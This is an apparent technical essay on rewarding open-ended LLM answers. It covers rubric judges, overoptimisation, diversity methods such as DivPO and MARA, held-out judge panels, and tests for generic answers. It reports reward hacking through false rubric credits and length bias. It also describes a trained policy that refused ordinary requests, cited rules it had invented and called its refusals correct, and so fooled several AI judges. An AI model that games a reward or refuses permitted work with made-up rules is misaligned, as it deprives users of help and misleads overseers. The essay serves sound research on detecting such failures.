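Judging answers by a rubric alone can be less accurate than judging them by overall impression. Marking criteria one at a time can miss how the parts of an answer work together. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward ranks answers correctly, the same AI judge scored 77.0 with rubrics, 80.0 with overall scores and 84.7 with both. Adding the programs raised this to 85.1.

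Training on the full reward raised the average score of four policies on five benchmarks by 4.7 to 8.7 points. A controlled comparison on a 7-billion-parameter policy shows more clearly what the rubrics contributed. On WritingBench, a test of writing tasks, the policy's score rose from 50.4 to 53.2 when trained on overall scores, 57.9 on rubrics and 59.3 on the full reward. But training on Skywork, an ordinary reward model, raised it to 58.7. The gap was much larger on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether explicit instructions were followed. There the policy scored 69.2 with the full reward and 56.1 with Skywork. Rubrics helped the policy follow stated requirements, but in open-ended writing the full reward was only slightly better than a good reward model.

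Weng and colleagues also ran a blind comparison of this policy's answers to 150 prompts before and after training. Four AI judges read each pair in both orders, and three human non-experts read each pair in random order.

| Majority verdict | Trained policy better | Tie | Original policy better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four AI judges | 63.3% | 23.3% | 13.3% |
| Three people | 50.7% | 40.7% | 8.7% |

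The human judges declared more ties than the AI judges, but when they chose a winner, they favoured the trained policy about as heavily. The comparison shows that training improved the policy, but not that another reward would have done worse. The instructions were also about general quality, so a better generic answer could win.

### Why errors among the best answers matter most

G is accurate and readable, so ranking it above S is an error near the top of the reward scale. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that such errors cause most overoptimisation, where true quality falls as the policy's training score keeps rising.

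In their model, the reference model's answers have true rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1, so a reward of 0.9 means that an answer is better than 90% of them. The training reward has the same spread but may put the answers in the wrong order. Let $q(u)$ be the true reward of an answer whose training reward is $u$. The optimal policy's average true reward is then

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)}.$$

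Because of the factor $e^{u/\beta}$, errors in the training reward matter far more among high-scoring answers than among low-scoring ones. At β = 0.1, the policy puts 63% of its probability on the top tenth of answers by training reward and 0.7% on the bottom half. A perfect training reward would raise the average true reward from 0.5 to 0.90. Reversing the order of the worse half would hardly change that average, but reversing the better half would reduce it to 0.60.

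More optimisation makes the second kind of error worse. With the better half reversed, the average true reward is 0.63 at β = 0.2, 0.60 at β = 0.1 and 0.55 at β = 0.05, and it returns to 0.5 as β approaches zero. The model reproduces the rise and fall that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured. Its reward is unusually tidy, but the exponential weighting doesn't depend on that.

### Refining a rubric on pairs of strong answers

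Zhang and colleagues use this argument to decide how to improve rubrics. GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric from the prompt. They then use the current rubric to score a pool of answers from strong models, and GPT-4.1 revises the rubric to distinguish the top two answers. They repeat the scoring and revision with each new rubric.

In one example, the prompt describes a girl with chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro both diagnosed a blood clot in a large vein behind the eyes and tied at 18 out of 20 points. The revised rubric added 2 points for saying that urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis and 1 point for noting that other nerves may be affected. Only the first answer met these two criteria, and it scored 25 out of 27 to the second answer's 22.

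For the nurse, a first rubric might cover only exercise, diet and sleep, so G and S could tie. Comparing the two answers could then lead to a new criterion, "fits meals around a night shift". This requires an answer like S in the pool. If every strong model wrote a version of G, the revised rubrics would only distinguish better stock advice from worse.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO and used GPT-4.1 to compare the trained model's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size. They also used HealthBench, which scores medical answers against criteria written by experts.

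| Reward used in training | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model, trained on the policy's own answers | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubric refined on one pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Rubric refined on one pair from a stronger model | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Rubric refined on four pairs from varied strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

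A rubric written from the prompt alone did no better than an ordinary reward model, so making a rubric specific to the prompt is not enough. The gains came from comparing strong and varied answers. In longer runs, policies trained on the first rubrics peaked early and declined quickly, while those trained on the most refined rubrics held their gains for much longer.

Even refined rubrics often failed to distinguish between good answers. On pairs of answers from the stronger Qwen model, they matched GPT-4.1's preference 47.9% of the time, up from 40.3% before refinement, with ties counted as errors. On pairs from the base model, the match rate rose from 66.2% to 69.8%.

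GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates. Zhang and colleagues chose this set-up to rule out disagreement between the writer and the judge, but it makes the win rates weaker evidence than the HealthBench gain. Neither result is much evidence about stories or personal advice. The hand-picked general prompts excluded creative and open-ended requests, and the published medical examples are mostly requests for a diagnosis or treatment. Only 1.0% of the changes to the medical rubrics added a requirement for specific, actionable recommendations, and 4.5% added rules that depend on context. The largest group, 16.7%, required explicit statements or justifications, so much of the improvement may be in completeness.

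### Training on answers that are good and rare

A better rubric changes which answer scores highest, but optimisation can still stop the policy from producing the others. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent this by changing the pairs that DPO trains on. The policy writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. Ordinary DPO uses the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. DivPO instead forms a top set and a bottom set, made up of the answers whose scores are within a fraction ρ of the score range from the highest and lowest scores. It chooses the rarest answer in the top set and rejects the most common one in the bottom set. Rarity can be measured by low probability under the policy, uncommon words, or an AI judge's assessment.

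Suppose the policy writes six answers to the nurse. Three versions of G score 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, S scores 0.95, a careless version of G scores 0.4, and an answer in the wrong language scores 0.2. DPO would train the policy to prefer the best version of G to the answer in the wrong language. With ρ = 30%, the top set contains the four answers scoring above 0.9, and DivPO would choose S because it is the least likely of them. It would reject the careless version of G because the policy is more likely to write that than the answer in the wrong language.

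The first test asked Llama-3.1-8B for a random person's first name, birthplace and job. The original model named the person Astrid more than 10% of the time. The researchers generated 10,000 descriptions and measured diversity as the number of distinct values divided by the number of valid answers, averaged over the three fields. Diversity was 24.1% for the original model, 8.5% after DPO and 54.1% after DivPO, where the policy kept generating new answers during training. Scores from a separate reward model barely changed. The paper's headline figure of "45.6%" more diversity is the percentage-point difference between DivPO and DPO. In relative terms, diversity was more than six times as high after DivPO as after DPO.

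When asked for five keywords for a story, DivPO with ρ = 30% used 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, but its quality score was 6.4% lower. The original Llama then wrote full stories from the keywords. Stories from DivPO's keywords at ρ = 20% had slightly more distinct words than stories from the original model's own keywords (784 against 766) and almost the same quality score (0.1603 against 0.1609). At ρ = 50%, the count rose to 921 and the score fell to 0.1528. Lanchantin and colleagues didn't train a model to write whole stories, so the results show only that varied keywords lead to varied stories.

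### A separate weight for variety

Soft Preference Learning, the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, splits the KL penalty so that variety and closeness to the reference model have separate weights:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] + \alpha\, H(\pi) - \beta\, H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, and $H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the cross-entropy, which is large when the policy writes answers that the reference model finds unlikely. The optimal policy is

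$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}.$$

When α equals β, this is the standard solution. Doubling α while holding β fixed halves the log-odds between any two answers. The table gives G's share after training if G and S are the only possible answers and G scores 0.3 higher.

| G's share in the reference model | α = β = 0.1 | α = 0.2, β = 0.1 | α = β = 0.2 |
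|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 69% | 53% |
| 80% | 99% | 90% | 95% |

A larger α weakens the influence of both the reward and the reference model. This is better for S than raising both weights if the reference model already favours G, and worse if it favours S. A larger α alone doesn't change which answer is more likely in either case, because halving the log-odds doesn't change their sign.

The researchers trained Mistral-7B on a public preference dataset and compared Soft Preference Learning with DPO sampled at higher temperatures, which make each word choice more random. Soft Preference Learning gave the better trade-off between quality and variety in all nine pairings of three quality measures with three variety measures. In six pairings, it also beat more careful sampling methods. Its quality fell at high settings too, but unlike high-temperature sampling, it never produced mostly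 nonsense.

On mathematics problems, more varied policies were less accurate on the first attempt. Standard DPO was best for easy and medium questions, and the more varied policies overtook it only on hard problems with many attempts. With 128 attempts at hard grade-school problems, Soft Preference Learning outperformed DPO by 10%. The nurse would usually read one plan, so she has less to gain from a policy that does well over 128 attempts.

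### Making all good answers equally likely

Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), from GX-Chen and colleagues, changes the reward so that the optimal policy gives all good answers the same probability. Equal rewards wouldn't be enough, because the policy would keep the reference model's preferences among them. MARA takes an answer $z$ that scores above a threshold and has a high probability under the reference model. Every other answer above the threshold then gets the reward

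$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The second term exactly offsets the reference model's preference for $z$. Suppose the reference model is 90 times as likely to write G as S, the threshold is 0.75, and β is 0.05. G keeps its score of 1.2. S's score of 0.8 is above the threshold, so its reward rises to 1.2 + 0.05 × ln 90, or about 1.425, and the optimal policy gives both answers the same probability. Without the change, the policy would write S about four times for every million times it wrote G.

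GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA increased variety without reducing quality in molecule design and on language tasks with and without checkable answers. It worked with both directions of the KL penalty and needed no separate measure of diversity. However, the threshold would make an outstanding plan that scores 1.6 no more likely than one that scores 0.8, so the developer must be willing to ignore every difference above the cut-off. That may be sensible where small differences in a reward model's scores are mostly noise.

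### Dividing the reward by frequency

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes inverse probability scaling, which divides each answer's reward by that answer's share of the sampled group before running GRPO as usual. This is meant to stop common answers from getting most of the updates. A minimum share keeps very rare answers from receiving huge rewards.

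In a group of eight with six copies of G and two of S, G's reward of 1.2 becomes 1.2/0.75 = 1.6 and S's reward of 0.8 becomes 0.8/0.25 = 3.2, so training now makes S more common. They balance when G has 60% of the probability and S has 40%, the same ratio as their original rewards.

This target makes sense when invalid answers earn zero and the size of the reward has a clear meaning. Scores from a Bradley–Terry reward model have no natural zero. Adding 5 to each score would change the target from 60/40 to about 52/48, even though the raters' preferences were the same. If a poor answer scored 0.4 on the original scale, the target would give it a sixth of the probability.

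The language-model tests used puzzles with a known, finite set of valid answers. Inverse probability scaling increased the share of these answers the policy found, from 16.0% to 43.9% for causal graphs, from 31.6% to 90.0% for three-dimensional shapes, and from 9.5% to 60.7% for logical rules. On the causal graphs, performance depended on how accurately frequency could be estimated from the group, and the share was only 17.6% with groups of four.

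Two plans for the nurse are almost never worded identically, so counting distinct plans requires deciding which differences matter. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) uses an AI judge to group solutions by strategy, ignoring superficial variation. Training then gives more weight to correct solutions from small groups. In mathematics, physics and medical reasoning, this raised the chance that at least one of many attempts was correct, without reducing accuracy on a single attempt. A judge used in the same way for advice could treat all the rewordings of G as one answer.

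### Ten different stock answers

Suppose the policy gives the nurse ten plans equally often, each based on a different activity, such as walking, swimming, cycling or yoga. The plans differ in content, so even a judge that ignores wording would count ten different plans. But each would suit an office worker equally well, and none covers when to eat or sleep around a night shift, so all ten fail the first two criteria of her rubric.

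Diversity terms can make this worse if the reward doesn't distinguish S from the stock plans. If the ten stock plans and S all score above MARA's threshold, each gets one eleventh of the probability, and the nurse sees S about 9% of the time. If the threshold is 1.0 and S scores 0.8, MARA doesn't make S more likely.

*Forty Shades of Blue* rewards variety only when an answer passes a quality threshold that depends on the prompt. This stops the policy from earning the bonus by changing language, padding its answers or going off-topic, but ten competent, generic plans could still pass. A threshold of 0.5 on the nurse's rubric would be more useful. It would exclude G, which scores 0.33, and admit S, which scores 0.89, so the bonus would reward variety among plans suited to people who work nights.

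Variety can also help a rubric work, because the judge can reward S only when a group contains it. If S's share of the policy's answers rises from 1% to 10%, the chance that a group of eight contains S rises from 8% to 57%. A diversity term early in training could therefore supply the specific answers, and rewarding them under the rubric could then make them common.

If the prompt is only "How do I get fit?", giving a tailored plan at random can satisfy people less than G does, as in the earlier example with three equal groups. A single answer containing all three groups' plans would let each person choose, but a policy could learn to write that answer without any variation between samples.

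## Judges kept out of training, and direct tests for generic answers

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a policy's training score can keep rising while its answers get worse. Developers therefore need a measurement that training doesn't optimize, such as scores from a held-out judge, which are used only to check the result.

### What a second judge can reveal

Suppose the training judge's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus an error, $T = q + e_T$, and the held-out judge's score is $H = q + e_H$. As training changes the policy's answers, the gap between the two average scores changes by

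$$\Delta(T - H) = \Delta e_T - \Delta e_H.$$

Subtracting the held-out judge's score from the training judge's score cancels true quality and leaves the difference between their errors. If the held-out judge's error stays about the same, a widening gap means the training judge increasingly overrates the policy, which is reward hacking. The change in the gap matters more than its size, because one judge may be stricter than the other from the start.

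If the training judge still does the scoring, a high score on new prompts rules out memorisation of the training prompts but not reward hacking. Suppose the policy learns to open with "Since you work night shifts" and then give the advice in G, and the judge scores such answers 0.4 too high. The policy will do the same for bakers and pilots whose prompts it has never seen, and the judge will overrate those answers too.

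Every 20 training steps, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests the policy on prompts unlike those in training. The training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade each answer. The paper tracks the stronger judge's score, the gap between the two judges' scores, and the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met but the stronger judge rejects. It also tracks the ordinary training reward, because a countermeasure could narrow the gap just by slowing training.

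### A panel of three judges

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as a panel of judges kept out of training in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field, they trained the model once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The panel used the same rubrics and grading instructions as the training judge, so any gap between their scores came from how the judges applied them.

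To separate real improvement from judging errors, the researchers looked at newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training judge marked as met at one checkpoint but not at the checkpoint 25 steps earlier. They defined

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}.$$

Suppose the training judge newly credits an answer to the nurse for fitting meals around a night shift (weight 3) and for giving a weekly amount of exercise (weight 2). If the whole panel rejects only the credit for meals, the rate is 3/(3 + 2), or 60%.

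| Training judge | Field | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate | Change in overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% | −2.26 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% | −1.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | −0.95 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend | −0.31 |

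The last column gives ratings on a seven-point scale from AI judges that didn't see the rubric.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and levelled off. The exploitation rates are lower bounds, since a single dissenting panel judge keeps a criterion out of the numerator. A rising rate alone doesn't prove that errors became more common, because the rate would also go from 39% to 65% if false credits stayed at 39 per checkpoint while genuine ones fell from 61 to 21. But the training reward kept climbing after the panel's score levelled off, and false credits that merely came and went wouldn't raise it. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine.

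GPT-5.4 sorted 53,447 false credits by cause. In 36.0% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In another 34.6%, the training judge credited something the answer left unstated. The remaining 29.4% were loose matches, such as accepting the right general topic in place of a specific claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three causes occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges.

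Errors like these can favour generic answers. Under the nurse's rubric, G should earn 3 of the 9 points and S should earn 8. If a judge accepts "more vegetables" as fitting meals around a night shift, and "start small" as keeping hard training away from the end of the shift, G earns all 9 points and scores higher than S.

The panel also makes mistakes. Its members agreed with expert graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, reports that 18 AI judges scored between 56% and 85% on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric criteria, where guessing would score 50%.

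### When the rubric leaves something out

A panel that grades with the training rubric can't detect a fault in that rubric, so Mahmoud and colleagues also asked the panel to compare the trained policy and the original model without using a rubric. In the medical run with the strong training judge, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

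In the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria for what an answer should include, and 8.6% to criteria for avoiding faults or being correct. After training, answers met 42.5% of the first kind, up from 27.6%, but 49.6% of the second kind, down from 51.6%. Answers also grew longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational because they didn't retrain the policy on rebalanced rubrics.

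Rubrics like these reward boilerplate. A standard medical disclaimer can earn points on many prompts while telling no particular patient anything useful.

Benchmarks built from rubrics can have the same fault. In the medical run with the strong judge, the policy's score on HealthBench was still rising at the end of training, although the panel, judging without a rubric, preferred the original model. HealthBench gives 76.1% of its weight to things an answer should include. A held-out judge therefore needs both different instructions and a different underlying model from the training judge.

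### Choosing when to stop

A held-out score can show when further training stops helping. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training judge's score did not show this decline, and in all four runs it peaked at the final checkpoint or within one evaluation of it.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a stopping signal that needs no judge. The policy writes ten answers to each prompt with the rubric $C$ in its instructions. The researchers then compute how likely the policy would have been to write the same answers without the rubric:

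$$\text{gap} = \text{mean}\big[\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, C)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. If the answers average −0.5 per token with the rubric and −0.8 without it, the gap is −0.3. It approaches zero as the policy learns to write, unprompted, what the rubric would have made it write. Within each run, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. But the gap can't register a fault that the rubric omits. In both runs with the strong judge it kept improving to the end, while judges without a rubric preferred the original model.

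Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score also inflates that score. With 18 equally good checkpoints and independent errors, the highest score would be about 1.8 standard errors too high on average. Checkpoints usually answer the same prompts, which makes their errors more alike and the inflation smaller. A fair final result still requires new prompts, and preferably another judge.

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon researchers monitored an eight-stage training recipe. In the coding stage, they kept the model from step 33, where accuracy on a separate set of programming problems peaked at 75.9%. A program checked the solutions, so there was no judge to exploit. The reported result may still be slightly optimistic because it is the peak score.

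The last stage of training used an open reward model from the Skywork family. Every five steps, the researchers used the same model to score answers to prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. The prompts were separate from the training set, but the scores couldn't have revealed reward hacking because they came from the reward model used in training. The researchers released iteration 29 but don't describe a rule for choosing it.

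Better evidence comes from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged the policy's answers against those of an older GPT-4 before and after this stage. The policy's win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Two measurements are too few to tell whether an earlier iteration would have done better. Chang and colleagues put this stage last partly to limit how long the policy trained on a reward it could exploit.

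### Judges that share a weakness

Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that a held-out judge can fail in the same way as the training judge. They used gpt-oss-120b, the strong training judge in the rubric study, as their reference judge. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 judges on the scores. Some learned to give a score directly, while others first imitated the reference judge's written reasoning and then trained with GRPO to match its scores.

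The researchers then trained policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps. The reference judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 separate prompts.

Most policies trained on judges without reasoning eventually got the top score of 9 from their training judge, while their score from the reference judge rose and then fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, raised the peak and delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either, nor did rubrics written by the reference judge.

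With reasoning judges, both scores kept rising, and the reference score climbed fastest after roughly 700 to 1,000 steps. But when the researchers read more than 100 answers from a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained on a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, they found that the policy was refusing ordinary requests, citing rules it had made up, and adding its own assessment that the refusal was correct.

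GPT-4.1 also scored this policy highly on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, preferring its answers to Gemini 2.0 Flash's 89.6% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 scored 89.2% and o3 scored 92.4%. On the hard prompts, this policy scored only 39.1%. Another policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compares pairs of answers, used related tricks to score 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts.

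The reference judge wasn't fully independent, since the training judges had learned from its scores and reasoning. GPT-4.1's judgments are stronger evidence of a shared weakness because it had no part in training, judged pairs instead of single answers, and saw a different mix of prompts. The trick still worked after the reference judge's instructions were rewritten to target it.

A judge's agreement with the reference judge on ordinary answers didn't predict how the reference judge would score the policies trained with it. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning reached 87.8, or 89.7 with rubrics, yet its policies' reference scores fell. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached only 85.9. A version that skipped the imitation step reached 85.1, and its policies' reference scores also fell.

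Adding judges helps only against errors that they don't share. If three judges each pass 10% of bad answers independently, only 0.1% get past all three. But if every judge passes the same 5% of bad answers, at least 5% get past all of them, however many there are, and training can move the policy towards those answers.

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, reading the answers exposed the problem, and an automated reader may be able to do the same. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test bed that plants known biases in a training judge, and a detector that looks for hacking in the answers written during training. *Checking the Checkers* reports that policies exploited six of eight planted biases, after 68 to 478 steps. An auditing agent with no access to the judge flagged all six affected runs.

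### Where people disagree with AI judges

People can catch errors that AI judges share. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on long-form requests, using a different reward for each copy. GPT-4 and human raters then scored the answers from 1 to 5.

| Reward used in training | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Words per answer |
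|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| GRM, a general reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| PrefBERT, a small model that compares the answer with a reference answer | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| ROUGE-L, word overlap with a reference answer | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |

GPT-4 rated the policy trained on GRM 0.40 points above the original model, but people rated it 0.66 points below. GRM's score rose with length, and by step 60 the policy was writing answers of the maximum length. The human raters found them too wordy.

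The human ratings also have weaknesses. Four of the paper's authors did the rating, though they couldn't see which model had written each answer. They covered 150 prompts, while GPT-4 rated answers to more than 3,300. PrefBERT's overall human rating of 3.36 is also lower than its published rating on each of the three datasets (3.5 to 3.6), so at least one of these figures must be wrong. If the overall figure is wrong, the gap between PrefBERT and GRM is larger than reported.

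Even human ratings of overall quality may hardly penalise generic answers. Li and colleagues report that the policy trained on ROUGE-L often gave generic answers. Asked to categorise several AI technologies, it gave a stock definition of each instead. Yet its average human rating was only 0.05 points below that of the policy trained on PrefBERT.

A developer can use human ratings before training to estimate how far to trust a judge. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, show that average agreement between judge and people is not enough, because optimisation favours the judge's highest-scoring answers. If $r$ is the judge's score, $J$ the human rating and $K$ the KL divergence from the starting distribution, the gain in human rating is approximately

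$$A\sqrt{K} + BK, \qquad A = \sqrt{2}\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(J,r)}{\mathrm{sd}(r)}.$$

$A$ measures how well the judge's scores track human ratings overall. $B$ depends on how highly people rate the answers at the extremes of the judge's scale, and a negative $B$ means the gain starts to level off. With $A = 0.5$ and $B = -0.4$, the predicted gain at $K = 0.1$ is 0.158 − 0.04, or about 0.12 points. The formula has the same form as Gao and colleagues' curve for best-of-n sampling.

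The approximation holds only for small amounts of optimisation. Choi and colleagues checked it up to $K = 0.1$, but even picking the better of two answers corresponds to $K \approx 0.19$. The approximation couldn't have predicted what Liu and colleagues' policies learned after a thousand steps.

### Controlling for length and style

Since judges often favour long, heavily formatted answers, some benchmarks try to remove that advantage. They extend the Bradley–Terry formula to

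$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma \cdot z\big),$$

where $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the models' underlying strengths, $z$ lists the differences in length and formatting between their answers, and $\gamma$ measures how much each difference sways the judge. The controlled win rate sets $z$ to zero. If model A's strength exceeds B's by 0.2 and longer answers add another 0.4, A wins 65% of comparisons, but 55% after the correction.

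*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of control to policies trained from Qwen3-4B-Base. On Arena-Hard, with Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the judge, the control lowered the win rates of policies trained on open-ended prompts by 2.4 to 2.9 points and left the ranking unchanged. The win rate of the policy trained with a reward model on chat prompts fell from 79.4% to 77.0%, still well above the 62.8% for a policy trained on checkable mathematics.

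Length control made a larger difference on AlpacaEval 2. The chat policy's win rate fell from 68.8% to 61.2%, while the win rate of a policy trained on half chat and half mathematics prompts fell from 68.1% to 54.0%. The gap between them grew from 0.7 to 7.2 points, even though the chat policy wrote longer answers.

Yin and colleagues also repeated three of the evaluations with Gemini 3.8 Flash as a second judge. It gave the chat policy a length-controlled win rate of 21.9%, compared with 61.2% from the first judge, but still ranked it first. So the order of the policies was more reliable than the size of their leads, although a weakness shared by both judges would also produce the same order.

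Developers can also penalise length during training. Chang and colleagues reduced the reward for overlong answers, but only when the reward was positive. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so which long answers are penalised depends on an arbitrary constant. Even the human-preferred answers in their source dataset had an average score of −4.2.

These corrections don't make G less generic. If G and S are similar in length and formatting, the corrections leave their comparison unchanged. If S is 100 words longer because it explains when to eat and sleep, length control may remove some of the credit it deserves for that useful detail.

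### Matching answers to prompts

A direct test for generic answers checks whether a judge can tell which prompt an answer was written for. It has five steps:

1. Collect eight similar prompts, such as fitness questions from people in different circumstances.
2. Have the policy answer each one.
3. Show a held-out judge one answer with all eight prompts in random order, and ask which prompt it belongs to.
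4. Repeat this for every answer and for many such sets of prompts, and compare the judge's accuracy with the 12.5% expected from guessing.
5. Run the same test on the reference model. If accuracy is lower for the trained policy, training has probably made its answers more generic.

G could belong to any of the eight prompts, so the judge would do no better than chance, which is 12.5%. It should match S to the right prompt almost every time. With 200 answers, the standard error around chance is 2.3 points, so an accuracy above about 17% would be unlikely to come from guessing.

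Unlike swapping prompts to test a reward model, this tests the policy's answers. The judge can also score each answer under all eight prompts instead of choosing one prompt. In the earlier example, G scored almost as well on other prompts as on the nurse's, while S scored 4.5 points lower on them. W, which repeats the nurse's words without giving a plan, also scored 4.5 points lower, so the drop is useful only alongside the score on the answer's own prompt.

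The result depends on the choice of prompts. If the other seven were about tax, the judge would match G to the fitness question every time. The test also doesn't distinguish a needlessly generic answer from a correct one, such as the plain reply to how much sleep adults need. Running the test on good human answers to the same prompts would show how often to expect a correct match.

A policy can also pass the test by repeating details from the prompt. G would be easy to match if it mentioned night shifts. The refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiment would also be easy to match, because the invented rules described the user's request, even though the refusal itself could have followed almost any request. A researcher can check for this by deleting every phrase that only restates the prompt and running the test again. S should still be recognisable from its meal times and training days, while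 matching for G should fall back to chance.

None of the studies described so far ran this test on a policy before and after reward training. The closest published evidence is Lu and colleagues' decoder. It shows that a model can measure the link between an answer and its prompt, but it does not show how much reward training weakens that link.

### Matching answers to users

The same method works across users. The prompt stays fixed at "How do I get fit?" while the policy receives a different profile each time. The judge is given one answer and several profiles, and has to pick the profile the answer was written for. In the example with three groups, the judge should match each tailored plan to the right group, but it could only guess for G.

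The profiles need to describe people who would want different answers. Two nurses with the same rota should get similar plans, so a judge's failure to tell those plans apart would not indicate a flaw in the policy. Judges can probably do this task well if they know what each person wants, as Gemini 3 Flash did in Ma and colleagues' benchmark.

Changing one fact gives a more precise test. A researcher changes "works nights" to "works days" in the nurse's profile and checks whether the meal times and training days change. Answers also vary by chance, so the comparison needs a control:

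$$\text{effect of the fact} = \bar d_{\text{different profiles}} - \bar d_{\text{same profile}},$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference in meaning between two answers. If answers differ by 0.30 across the two profiles and by 0.28 when the policy answers the same profile twice, the night shifts account for only 0.02. This test detects a policy that ignores the user, but it can't show whether the change helped. A policy that moved the nurse's hardest workout to the morning after a night shift would pass.

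### Counting distinct answers

To find collapse across samples, a researcher draws perhaps 16 answers to one prompt and has a judge group those that give essentially the same advice. If group $k$ contains $n_k$ of the $n$ answers, the effective number of distinct answers is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{\sum_k n_k(n_k - 1)}.$$

This number is one divided by the chance that two different answers from the sample fall in the same group. If a sample of 16 has 12 versions of one plan and four of another, the result is 240/144, or about 1.7. If no two answers fall in the same group, the formula has no finite value and the researcher needs a larger sample. A sample of 16 will also usually miss a plan that the policy rarely writes.

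The best published figures of this kind are Karouzos and colleagues' estimates for Olmo 3, which roughly halved between the base model and the finished versions. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a case from a study of AI agents in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while the variety of outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. The figure is second-hand and has little detail, but it illustrates how outputs can lose most of their variety while a quality score stays steady.

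The tests give different results for four policies that might answer the nurse:

| What the policy writes | Judge matches it to her prompt | After deleting mentions of her job | Distinct plans among 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| G every time | About 1 in 8 | About 1 in 8 | 1 |
| One of ten stock plans at random | About 1 in 8 | About 1 in 8 | About 8 |
| G with a mention of her shifts | Nearly always | About 1 in 8 | 1 |
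| S every time | Nearly always | Usually | 1 |

Counting distinct plans alone would rank the ten stock plans first and couldn't distinguish S from G. The matching test distinguishes S from G, but only deleting the mentions distinguishes S from a version of G that has her job added. The researcher still needs someone who understands night work to read S and judge whether it is workable.

These tests also have to stay out of training. If matching accuracy became part of the reward, the policy could raise it by adding odd details that fit only one prompt and don't help the reader.
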